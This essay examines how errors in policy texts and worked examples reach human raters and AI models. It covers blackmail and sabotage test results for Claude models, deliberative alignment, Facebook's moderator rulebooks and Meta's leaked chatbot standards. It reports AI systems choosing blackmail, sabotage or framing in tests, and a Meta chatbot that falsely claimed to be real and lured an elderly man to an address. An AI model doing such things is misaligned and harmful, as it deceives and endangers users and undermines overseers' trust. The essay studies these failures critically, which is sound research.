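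This is the missing-example fault on a large scale. To correct it, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the failed ones, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with broader methods. In a separate experiment, adding descriptions of tools to old chat exercises improved behavior in the blackmail tests, although the model never needed the tools.

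### Training on the policy text

A developer can also train a model on the policy itself. OpenAI does this with a method called deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). It has several steps:

1. A reasoning model receives a request along with the relevant safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
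3. The developers remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model has to learn to recall the policy on its own.
4. In further training, a judge model with access to the policy scores the model's new answers, and the software rewards high scores.

No rater has to write or label the answers. But if the policy contains a wrong example, the model that writes the training answers and the model that grades them both receive it, and the grader would reward the error. A clear rule elsewhere in the policy offers some protection, because the model writes out its reasoning and may detect the conflict. Reasoning models sometimes did so when examples in a prompt contradicted an instruction.

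Training on policy text does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes deliberative alignment as helpful but incomplete, partly because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some unsafe behavior in reasoning models to the base model, the model before its safety training. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on the company's own tests of compliance with the *Model Spec*.

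Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should think and behave. Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write many documents about it, along with stories about AI characters who behave well. The documents resembled ordinary web text and did not show Claude answering users. After training on a large collection of both, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the constitution does not mention the test scenarios.

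The researchers also converted documents into questions and answers with the same content, and models recalled the facts better from the documents. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn facts mainly from documents and learn how to use them from chats. If so, a mistaken passage in a constitution might be especially persistent when it reaches a model through documents, since hundreds of generated documents could repeat it as a fact about Claude. The models that recalled the constitution best also tended to behave best in the blackmail test, so a false belief would probably affect behavior too.

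### Cases or reasons

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much of a model's behavior to specify through rules and cases. OpenAI compares its *Model Spec* to a constitution together with case law, because general principles cannot anticipate every situation and the difficult ones need explicit rulings. Its examples usually pair a compliant answer with a non-compliant one, often for a prompt near an important boundary. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides the plan, while the non-compliant one first makes the user confront ethical questions.

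One advantage of a written ruling is that outsiders can check it. OpenAI argues that if the policy were only "be helpful and safe," people could not debate which requests a model should refuse, and the model would make all of those decisions. A reader who objects to the tobacco example can point to it, and OpenAI can change it. An error in a model's general judgment is harder to find because it isn't written down.

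Anthropic's constitution relies more on explanation. Its main argument against narrow rules is that a model may draw the wrong lesson from them. Suppose a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the user. The model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user, and apply that lesson elsewhere. Betley's results make this worry more credible, although training on a rigid rule about professional help is much milder than training on thousands of answers with hidden security holes.

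In October 2026, OpenAI moved somewhat in the same direction. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision groups the guidance under faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also drops most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

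Examples written under a rule can still reflect it after the rule is removed. OpenAI wants the examples in the *Model Spec* to demonstrate good tone and style as well as the right decision. Models could therefore keep learning a style from an example written under the old rules on style after those rules were removed, and checking the example's decision would not reveal the problem.

The revision still has rules, including firm limits and a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in practice. Mowshowitz still sees it as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is testing new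 training methods to teach the values, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they do not show a reader or a model what to do when those considerations conflict. On the musicians' forum, a threat to drown every trombonist would be an example of this kind. Any rater would reject it without guidance, and knowing the verdict would not help them judge "Trombonists can't count to five." Guideline writers rarely get such examples wrong, which is an advantage over boundary cases.

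Kutasov and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models generalize better from reasons than from cases. They generated scenarios in which an AI system could reach its goal by unethical means, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant declined to do so. One set of answers mostly ignored the unethical option. Another set came from a model with extra instructions about ethics in its prompt, and more often explained why the option was wrong. The researchers removed the extra instructions before training. Then, in separate tests, they measured how often each trained model chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

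| Training answers | Amount of text | Misaligned behavior in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Assistant declines | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant declines and discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Assistant declines and discusses its values | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

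(A token is a word or part of a word.) The answers in the second and third rows had the same verdict, but training on the ones that gave reasons reduced misaligned behavior far more. The last row is more surprising, because in that training the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The training still worked in a different kind of situation, which suggests that the model learned something broader than a list of forbidden actions.

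The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of reasons. The extra instructions also encouraged honesty, openness and respect for human decisions, so the answers may have been better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and they tested the methods mainly on Anthropic's smaller models. The explanations appeared in the assistant's answers, since the researchers had switched off its hidden reasoning.

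A study from the Anthropic Fellows Program supports the same conclusion with a different design. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the researchers trained a model on texts that explained its intended values, then on examples of specific behavior. The model followed those values better than one trained on the examples alone, including in situations the training had not covered. Kutasov and colleagues also got their best results by combining explanations with examples.

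These experiments used reasons that the researchers considered sound. If reasons help a model extend a correct verdict to new situations, they should also help it extend a wrong one. Similarly, the category name "wolves" led Pradhan's annotators to accept more wolves as dogs than a picture did. In the last step of producing Anthropic's advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant section of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19% instead of about 1%. A mistake in that section could have entered every answer written from it, along with a persuasive argument for the mistake.

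## Errors found in Facebook's instructions to moderators

Experiments can show that flawed instructions change what raters and models do, but not whether large companies issue them. Much of the public evidence on that is about Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Journalists have obtained parts of its internal rulebooks, and the company has had to answer questions from the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against its decisions. Most of the known errors were in rules, lists and exceptions, and few were in worked examples.

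### The 2018 leak

In December 2018, The New York Times' *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* described more than 1,400 pages of instructions to moderators, provided by an employee who feared that Facebook had too much power and was making too many mistakes. Facebook confirmed the documents were authentic but said it had since updated some of them. It sent its guidelines to more than 7,500 moderators, a number it revised to around 15,000 after the article came out.

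The instructions came from dozens of slide presentations and spreadsheets made by different parts of the company, with no master file. Facebook described them as training materials, but moderators said they used them for daily reference. If so, moderators would have read the same mistake each time they looked up a faulty slide.

One slide told Facebook's moderators that any post degrading an entire religion broke Indian law and should be flagged for removal. Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar, pointed out that Indian law prohibits blasphemy only under certain conditions, such as when the speaker intends to inflame violence. Moderators who followed the slide would have flagged lawful posts, though the number depends on the slide's exact wording. A companion New York Times article, *5 Takeaways From Facebook’s Leaked Moderation Documents*, describes the slide more broadly, as covering almost any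 criticism of religion.

Another slide stated that Indian law prohibits calls for an independent Kashmir, which some legal scholars dispute. It told moderators to "look out for" the phrase "Free Kashmir," a lawful slogan that many activists use. Facebook said it only wanted moderators to examine such posts more closely. The phrase resembles a worked example that doesn't show whether the post should be removed. A moderator could easily have made the wrong decision, especially since Facebook also warned that ignoring violations could get the company blocked in India.

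Facebook's hate speech guidelines for Myanmar contradicted one of its own decisions. In spring 2018, the company banned positive mentions of Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group that had used the platform to incite violence against Muslims. But the guidelines told moderators not to remove posts supporting the group, so moderators who followed them would have left up posts that Facebook had banned. Months later, such posts were still widespread. Facebook corrected the mistake only after The New York Times asked about it.

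Facebook's instruction to remove fundraising appeals for volcano victims in Indonesia is harder to classify. Facebook gave it because a co-sponsor of the appeals was on its list of banned groups. The instruction was consistent with the general rule that moderators had to remove any post that praised, supported or represented a listed group. Facebook may have meant to deny banned groups all favorable publicity, which was a disputed policy, or the rule may have lacked an exception for disaster relief because nobody had thought about it.

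Some entries were out of date. Facebook last revised its Balkans file in 2016, but that version still listed the Bosnian war criminal Ratko Mladic, arrested in 2011, as a fugitive. This error probably did little harm, because moderators would remove praise of Mladic whether or not he was in prison. A slide gave his name as "Rodney Young," apparently because of a faulty machine translation, which could have caused more confusion. The file's most serious fault was probably that it had little on the ultranationalist groups stoking political violence in the region.

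The list of banned groups was also skewed, even if every entry was correct. It included dozens of far-right groups in Germany, where the authorities scrutinize Facebook, but only one in neighboring Austria.

### Training slides with sample cases

An earlier set of documents did include worked examples. In 2017, ProPublica reported on a training slide that asked which of three groups Facebook protected from hate speech: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men. Facebook had a list of protected traits, such as race, sex and religion, and fully protected a group only if every trait that defined it was on the list. Age and driving were not on it. Facebook called groups like female drivers "subsets" and allowed many attacks on them.

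The slide was a good way to teach the rule, because trainees who answered according to their sympathies would get it wrong and have to learn why. It also matched Facebook's policy, so it was not an error. The law professor Danielle Citron objected to the policy itself, saying it would protect the people who least needed it.

However, Facebook may have based the policy on a few unrepresentative examples and generalized too far from them, as raters can. A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that Facebook left subsets unprotected because some of them, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive. The resulting rule also left black children unprotected.

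The rule affected posts that did not resemble the quiz. Facebook left up a US congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims, because the word "radicalized" limited the target to a subset of Muslims, and deleted a post by the poet Didi Delgado that called all white people racist. These decisions don't show how much the slide influenced moderators, since anyone applying the written rule would have made the same ones.

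Other examples depended on fine distinctions. After Syrian refugees began arriving in Europe, Facebook gave migrants partial protection. Users could call them "filthy" but not "filth." Moderators can apply this rule quickly because they only have to check whether the word is a noun, but two posts with almost the same meaning get opposite verdicts.

Facebook also allowed hate symbols in political messages, and illustrated the rule with a picture of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, with a swastika added to his sleeve. This picture alone would give a moderator little help in judging a swastika on a poster for a far-right march, which is also a political message. This may be a gap in the training, but ProPublica does not link the picture to any wrong decision.

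### Conflicting sources of guidance

Moderators had to consult several other sources even when a slide was accurate. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. The moderators' main source was Facebook's community standards, which had a public version and a longer internal one. A 15,000-word document called Known Questions gave further guidance on difficult points until Facebook merged it into the internal version in 2018. Moderators also discussed unclear cases among themselves and sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

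The most troublesome source was Workplace, an internal social network where managers posted new guidance almost every day. Workplace ranked posts by how much attention they got, so an old instruction could appear above the one that replaced it. After events such as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers would tell moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. Six people told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed.

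The moderators' accounts are the closest the reporting comes to direct evidence that outdated examples cause errors. The moderators blamed their mistakes on posts that each gave a verdict on a particular video. Their accounts may be incomplete, since most participants in Allen's experiments did not mention the earlier example that had misled them. They may also be self-serving, because mistakes lowered moderators' accuracy scores. And the moderators may have applied the old verdict only to the same video, not to similar ones.

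Facebook also sent slides on special topics to Cognizant, and these had factual errors. They listed some US representatives as senators, gave the wrong date for an election, and misspelled the name of the high school in the Parkland shooting. Most of these errors were embarrassing but unlikely to change a moderator's decision.

Facebook's contractor sometimes made up rules where Facebook had none. The community standards did not explicitly prohibit erotic asphyxiation, so a Cognizant team leader decided that images of choking were acceptable unless the fingers pressed into the person's skin, according to three former moderators. Managers discouraged staff from taking questions to Facebook, so Facebook was less likely to learn of such rules or compare them with other contractors' practice. Facebook told Newton that the moderators' stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience.

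### The missing exception for Öcalan

With so many sources, Facebook could lose part of its policy without noticing. *Öcalan's isolation*, a July 2021 Oversight Board decision, describes how this happened.

On January 25, 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan and called for a discussion about ending his solitary confinement in Turkey. Öcalan helped found the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Turkey classify as terrorist. Facebook, which owns Instagram, removed posts that supported Öcalan or the PKK. The user encouraged hunger strikes, protests, legal action, newspaper opinion pieces, reading groups and memes, but did not mention the PKK, endorse violence or call for his release.

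Facebook's software flagged the post, and on February 12 a moderator removed it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. When the user appealed, Facebook replied that it could not review the decision because the pandemic had reduced its capacity. A second moderator reviewed the post anyway and reached the same verdict. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board.

While preparing its explanation for the Board, Facebook found that it had written an exception for such posts in 2017, partly in response to international concern about Öcalan's imprisonment. The exception let users discuss the prison conditions of people on Facebook's list of dangerous individuals. Facebook had not shared it across its policy team, and failed to transfer it to a new review system in 2018. A copy remained in a training annex, but it was hard to find during ordinary reviews, and the moderator in this case did not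 have access to it. Facebook restored the post on April 23, 2021.

The missing exception may not fully explain the mistake, because the Board concluded that the post did not count as support even under the remaining rules. Still, Facebook's internal guidance defined a "call to action in support" as a call for people to do something that would further a banned organization or its cause. A moderator who didn't have the exception could easily have applied that definition to a post encouraging hunger strikes and protests. According to a later Oversight Board report, the Board asked why the moderators had seen the post as a call to support Öcalan or the PKK, and Facebook replied that it does not require moderators to record their reasons.

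The two moderators' agreement is also weaker evidence of faulty instructions than it seems. Users normally have to exhaust Facebook's own appeals before they can go to the Board. If the second moderator had recognized the mistake, Facebook would have restored the post and the case would probably never have reached the Board. Cases that do reach it will therefore often include two wrong decisions, whether or not the instructions were at fault.

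Facebook could not say how many other posts it had wrongly removed while the exception was missing, or how many posts mentioning Öcalan it had removed in the previous five years. The company did not measure error rates for individual rules within this policy, or for exceptions that appeared only in its internal guidance. Users could not point out the omission because Facebook had never published the exception. Facebook learned of the omission only because this user kept appealing, and few appeals get that far. In the third quarter of 2021, users submitted an estimated 339,000 cases to the Oversight Board, which assigned three to its panels.

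### Meta's response

The first of the Board's 12 recommendations was to restore the exception to moderators' guidance immediately. Meta promised to do this within two weeks in its August 2021 reply, *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK*. By November, Meta (2021) reported that it had shared updated guidance with its moderation teams worldwide. It later gave moderators examples of posts that did and did not count as support.

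The Board also asked the company to check its classifiers and, where necessary, remove training data from decisions that were wrong because of the missing exception. Meta declined, explaining that moderators decide by answering a series of guiding questions and that their answers help train its automated systems. The exception was part of additional reference material with details and examples, not of the questions themselves. Meta therefore concluded that no training data resulted directly from the exception and that its absence had not affected the automated systems.

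This conclusion does not follow from Meta's description. A moderator who knew about the exception could have answered the questions about the Öcalan post differently from one who did not, and Meta trains its systems on the answers. The accordion entry reaches the forum's classifier in the same way. Meta's argument would work if the reference material never changed moderators' answers, but Meta also says that the material makes their decisions more accurate, and that they reach those decisions by answering the questions.

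The effect on the classifiers may still have been small if moderators correctly left up most posts about prison conditions. Meta gave no figures that would settle this. Its software did flag the Öcalan post, but a picture of a banned person might have been enough to trigger the flag. The Oversight Board cited Meta's refusal again in a later case, when it warned about automated systems that remove too much under the same policy.

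Another recommendation was to publish the results of a search for other lost policies, with a description of each and the period it was missing. In February 2022, Meta reported that moderators were correctly applying all its established policies, but that it had found and fixed two instances of outdated guidance in training materials. It did not identify the topics or say how long the guidance had been out of date. Meta believed the outdated guidance had little or no effect on moderators' decisions because newer guidance covered the same topics in more detail.

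That is plausible, since moderators who could not find a correct exception in a training annex may not have read outdated advice in similar places either. But moderators in Phoenix followed outdated posts even after managers had posted newer ones, so people do not always use better guidance when it exists. Meta also decided not to publish separate error rates for its rules on praise and support. Those rates might have helped outsiders notice another missing exception.

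### Few of the errors were worked examples

The table sorts the main cases by type. Two of them are included for comparison, because they had no proven error.

| Instruction | Type of fault | Worked example? |
|---|---|---|
| Indian law on religion | Wrong rule | No |
| "Free Kashmir" | Disputed account of the law | Partly: a sample phrase without a verdict |
| Support for Ma Ba Tha | Rule that contradicted a ban | No |
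| Indonesian fundraising appeals | Missing exception or disputed policy | Nearly: a verdict on particular posts |
| Mladic as a fugitive | Wrong fact | No |
| Far-right groups in Germany and Austria | Uneven list | No |
| Quiz about white men | None, but a disputed policy | Yes |
| Zuckerberg with a swastika | Possibly too few examples | Yes |
| Workplace posts about videos | Outdated verdicts | Nearly: cases with verdicts |
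| Images of choking | Contractor's own rule | No |
| Öcalan's prison conditions | Missing exception | No |

The two clearest worked examples both stated Facebook's policy correctly. This is only weak evidence that wrong examples are rare, because outsiders can recognize factual and legal errors much more easily than wrong verdicts on sample posts. A lawyer can check a statement about Indian law, and anyone can look up whether Mladic is in prison, but a reader has to know what policy Facebook intended to recognize a wrong verdict. Journalists also had fewer chances to find wrong verdicts in lists and country files than in a document made up largely of sample answers, such as Meta's later standards for its chatbots.

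The leaks cannot show how common these faults were. The 1,400 pages came from an employee who was worried about mistakes, and the journalists reported the most striking ones. Dividing the reported errors by the number of pages would not give a useful rate, because some errors may have gone unnoticed and some pages affect far more decisions than others. One wrong slide about religion in India, for example, could affect more decisions than a hundred mistakes about obscure groups.

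Facebook's own figures do not show how many moderation errors came from faulty instructions. Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, told The New York Times that even 99% accuracy would leave many mistakes among billions of posts a day. At that rate, moderators and software would make 10 million wrong decisions per billion posts. The Oversight Board shortlisted 28 users' cases in the third quarter of 2021, and Meta decided that it had been wrong in 13 of them, but these cases are not a random sample because the Board picked them from hundreds of thousands of appeals. In 2025, Zuckerberg said that the company's moderation had led to "too many mistakes," but BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* notes that Meta provided no data on error rates.

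## Meta's leaked standards for its chatbots

Meta's standards for its AI chatbots are a better test case than Facebook's rulebooks for moderators, where few of the known mistakes were in worked examples. The chatbot standards rely largely on sample answers, and Meta has called some of those answers errors. Reuters revealed the standards on August 14, 2025, in an article that Global News also ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

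The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," is more than 200 pages long and covers the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Staff and contractors who built and trained these products used it to decide which answers to treat as acceptable. Entries typically pair a user's request with answers or pictures marked acceptable or unacceptable, and some add a reason.

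Meta cautioned that acceptable answers are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable," so "acceptable" set a minimum. But a rater who uses only the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" gives a good answer the same label as a barely tolerable one, and a model trained on those labels can't learn the difference.

### Where Meta drew the line

The table shows some entries for which both sides of the line are known.

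| Request | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph about race | An argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people | A comparison of Black people to animals |
| A false article about a British royal's health | With a statement that the claim is untrue | Without one |
| A picture of "kids fighting" | A boy punching a girl in the face | A girl impaling another girl |
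| A picture of a man disemboweling a woman | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw | The man attacking her with it |
| A picture of someone hurting an old man | Injury short of death or gore | Death or gore |

The entries on violence are fairly consistent. The chatbot was allowed to show an assault or a threat but not the worst injuries, and it could answer an extreme request with a milder picture. Many people would object to allowing a picture of a boy punching a girl, but that verdict fits the entries around it, so their objection would be to the policy rather than to an error in the example.

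The entry on race relies on an exception in Meta's hate speech ban that allowed statements demeaning people because of a protected characteristic. Jackson (2025) explains in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* that the chatbot could demean a group but not "dehumanize" it, which is why the argument about intelligence passed and the comparison to animals did not. Facebook's moderators applied a similar distinction when they let users call migrants "filthy" but not "filth."

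Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. A company might leave up a user's argument about race and intelligence because it does not want to police opinions. That reason doesn't apply when the company's own software writes the argument. If Meta adapted this entry from its rules for users, it may have kept the verdict without checking whether the reason for it still applied.

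Another entry shows that a written reason can do a lot of damage. It allowed a chatbot to tell a user that doctors usually treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) quotes the reason given, that there is "no policy requirement for information to be accurate." The same reason would permit a wrong drug dose or a false claim about a vaccine. It is also hard to reconcile with the entry on the British royal, because an article would need no disclaimer if accuracy never mattered. Meta may have required the disclaimer to avoid defaming a living person, but a rater who wasn't told this would have trouble telling which false answers need one.

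One entry dealt with a request for an image of Taylor Swift topless, covering her breasts with her hands. According to Reuters, the chatbot could refuse by producing a picture of Swift holding an enormous fish instead. Jackson describes the same entry as permission to show female public figures topless if a fish covers their breasts. This shows how easily a reader can mistake an example of a refusal for a permitted picture, although Jackson was summarizing Reuters' article, so it doesn't test how contractors read the entry.

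### What a narrow "unacceptable" implies

An example of unacceptable content can mislead even when its verdict is right, if it shows only an extreme case. Suppose the musicians' forum's only example of a banned insult is a post calling accordion players vermin, and a rater has to judge a post calling trombonists dim. The example doesn't cover that post, but the rater may infer that milder insults are allowed, because otherwise the author would have chosen a milder example.

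This inference can be reasonable. Suppose there are four kinds of post, from mildest to worst: mocking musicians' taste, calling them dim, calling them vermin and threatening them. The rater knows that calling them vermin is banned, and considers three rules equally likely:

- The strict rule bans all four kinds.
- The middle rule bans everything from "dim" upward.
- The loose rule bans everything from "vermin" upward.

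Bayes' rule says how the example should change these odds:

P(rule | example) ∝ P(rule) × P(author picks this example | rule)

If the author picked a banned kind of post at random, the chance of picking "vermin" is 1/4 under the strict rule, 1/3 under the middle one and 1/2 under the loose one. The probability of the loose rule, which lets the trombonist post through, rises from 33% to

(1/2) / (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2) ≈ 46%

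The probability that the loose rule is the right one rises if the rater expects authors to choose borderline cases. If the rater is sure that the author always illustrates a ban with the mildest post it covers, it is 100%, because such an author would pick "vermin" only under the loose rule. If the rater thinks there is an even chance that the author works this way, it is 72%. OpenAI recommends borderline examples for good reasons, but raters who are used to them will be more confident that anything milder than an unacceptable example is allowed.

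Comparing posts with examples has the opposite effect. In the exemplar model, a rater who has seen only unacceptable examples would call every post unacceptable, and some language models in Liu's tests and the Bluesky study did something similar. A narrow negative example could therefore make readers too lenient if they ask what the author meant, but too strict if they ask what the post resembles.

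In Meta's standards, both habits would have made readers more lenient, because the limits appeared alongside explicit permissions. A contractor who had read the entry on race would probably also accept a paragraph arguing that a group is lazy or dishonest, because it resembles the permitted argument about intelligence and doesn't compare anyone to an animal.

The entries on children had the same structure. They permitted romantic conversation with a child and admiring descriptions of a child's looks, and gave sample lines for each. They prohibited describing sexual acts to a child in roleplay and describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's chatbots are for users aged 13 and over, so the second prohibition, taken literally, protected only children who were not supposed to be using them. A contractor could infer that the rule for a 14-year-old was looser. Reuters published only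 a small part of the document, so another entry may have covered teenagers.

A sample phrase can also narrow a ban. Meta prohibited definitive medical advice in language such as "I recommend." The answer about crystals makes a false statement about how doctors treat cancer without recommending anything. A contractor who checked for the phrase would let the answer through, although a patient could easily take it as advice.

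Meta's standards had no rule against chatbots claiming to be real people or suggesting meeting in person. Horwitz reports the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had become confused after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him, told him repeatedly that she was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025, he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later. A contractor who checked those messages against the standards would have found no rule against the invitation or the claim to be real. The missing rule may not have caused the chatbot's behavior, since a model can learn to flirt and invent addresses from its other training.

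### Was it an error?

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the examples and notes on romance with children, which Meta had removed, were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies." Whether they were errors depends on what policy Meta intended before Reuters asked about them.

The wording of the entries counts against the explanation, which suggests that the "examples and notes" did not match the rules around them. Meta had stated the permissions as general rules, beginning "It is acceptable to," and the sample lines illustrated those rules accurately, so any error was in the rules too.

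The limits are also hard to explain as a clerical error, such as pasting a line into the wrong column. They distinguish romantic conversation from descriptions of sexual acts and include a separate limit for children under 13. The writer had evidently thought about what to allow, but could still have misunderstood Meta's policy.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Approval makes Meta responsible for the entries, but it doesn't establish that the approvers knew about them. People who approve 200 pages do not necessarily read every entry, and a lawyer may check the sections on defamation and leave the rest to colleagues.

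Some current and former employees told Reuters that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Such pressure could lead a company to adopt a permissive policy, or an employee to write examples that permit more than the policy does.

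The best evidence for Meta's explanation is the ban that Stone cited on content that sexualizes children and on sexualized roleplay between adults and minors. If Meta already had that ban in writing when someone drafted the entries, the entries could have contradicted a settled policy. But whether they did depends on what "sexualized" means. Whoever wrote them may have believed that the ban allowed romance without sexual acts. In that case, the entries misinterpreted the policy, which was unclear enough to allow that reading.

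Meta also removed the entries within two weeks of Reuters' questions. A company would do this whether it had found a mistake or wanted to abandon an indefensible policy. Meta's choice of what to keep is more informative. It did not revise other passages that Reuters had asked about, including those that let chatbots give false information and have romantic roleplay with adults. Meta apparently stood by these as policy, which gives some support to its claim that the entries on children were different. But the entries on children were also the hardest to defend in public, so Meta had reason to single them out whether or not they were a mistake.

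### The 2024 messages

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, is suing Meta over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026, the state made public court records containing internal messages about the companion chatbots that Meta had released in early 2024. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report carried by DZRH News, describes several of the messages.

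In March 2024, two employees discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use. They also wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. According to a summary of a February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. But he also thought, according to another message that month, that the chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers, at least, and that adults should not be able to have romances with underage characters.

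Together, these messages describe a position much like the leaked entries, with romance allowed for minors, explicit material barred and more protection for younger users. This makes it more likely that the entries followed from product decisions. The evidence is not conclusive, because a plan to offer romance chatbots to 17-year-olds is not a decision to allow romantic language with an eight-year-old, the age in one of the leaked examples. The messages in the report do not mention the entries, and Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents the state cited. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even these documents show Zuckerberg asking for limits.

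Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to part of the plan in January 2024, writing that romantic AI characters under 18 for adult users were not "advisable or defensible." Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. The leaked entries were about child users, not child characters, but people who objected to romantic child characters would probably also have noticed the problem with the entries. If Sinha and Davis objected to the entries and were overruled, Meta made a policy decision, but a drafting error is more plausible if nobody showed them the entries.

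### Records that would decide it

The most useful evidence would be an edit history showing who wrote each entry, when they wrote it, and whether reviewers commented on it. The history would fit Meta's account if one author added the entries shortly before approval, without discussion, but not if it showed a debate about the age limit. It would also help to know whether the ban that Stone cited was older than the entries, and whether their authors had consulted it.

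Records of contractors' work would also help. If supervisors marked contractors wrong for following the entries, Meta was treating the entries as errors before the publicity, but if supervisors marked those contractors right, the entries were working as policy, whatever the company says now. Answers to contractors' questions would be especially informative, because an answer confirming the entries would be hard to call a drafting mistake.

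Members of Congress have asked for much of this. On August 15, 2025, the day after Reuters' article, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) opened an investigation with *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, which demanded every draft of the standards with the changes marked. He also asked for the guidelines that Meta's evaluators used, and for records showing who had decided to remove or revise parts of the document, when and why. A few weeks later, Senator Edward Markey (2025) asked how Meta adds and approves examples, and whether the red teams that attack its chatbots to find weaknesses have access to the standards. He also asked for new examples of acceptable answers to minors.

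According to Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation*, Meta missed Hawley's first deadline, citing a technical issue, and then began to provide documents. Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reports that New Mexico accused Meta of refusing to hand over its chatbot records in full, while Meta's lawyers argued that the records were irrelevant and outside an earlier court order. The Federal Trade Commission has opened a broader inquiry into companion chatbots from Meta, Alphabet, Snap, OpenAI and xAI. Neither the inquiries nor the lawsuit has yet made public an edit history or the name of anyone who wrote the entries on children.

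### The revised guidelines

Meta declined to give Reuters its updated standards, but Business Insider later obtained guidelines that contractors were using to train the chatbots. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that the guidelines bar anything that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. They also bar romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, and bar giving minors advice about romantic or intimate physical contact. Chatbots may still discuss abuse, for example to explain in general terms how grooming works, and may give minors non-sexual advice about social problems.

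These rules leave much less room to infer from a narrow limit that anything milder is acceptable. The old entries banned the worst form of a behavior and allowed milder forms, whereas the new ones ban romantic roleplay with minors altogether. The permitted cases now differ from the banned ones in purpose, such as education or prevention, and not only in degree. A contractor who sees an unfamiliar romantic exchange with a minor no longer has to decide how explicit it is.

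One of the new bans may still be too narrow. According to Fox News' summary, chatbots must not sexualize children under 13 "in any way," which could again leave a reader unsure what is allowed at 14. The bans on romantic roleplay with minors and on playing characters under 18 cover most such cases, but not a sexual remark about a teenager outside roleplay. Stone told Business Insider that the guidelines reflect Meta's policy of prohibiting sexualized or romantic roleplay involving minors, and that the company has additional guardrails.

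### Effects on labels and chatbots

Contractors used the leaked standards in training, so the entries on children could have affected their labels. Any effect would depend on how often contractors saw conversations with users who said they were children, and on whether they followed the entries in those cases. Meta has published no figures on either. Some contractors may have rejected answers that the standards allowed, as annotators in the dog experiment often did when an example contradicted the ordinary meaning of a word.

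The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages, including minors, and graphically described children's bodies. The leaked entries barred descriptions of sexual acts in roleplay with a child, so something else must have contributed, such as the models' original training text, weak filters or the characters that users had created. Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

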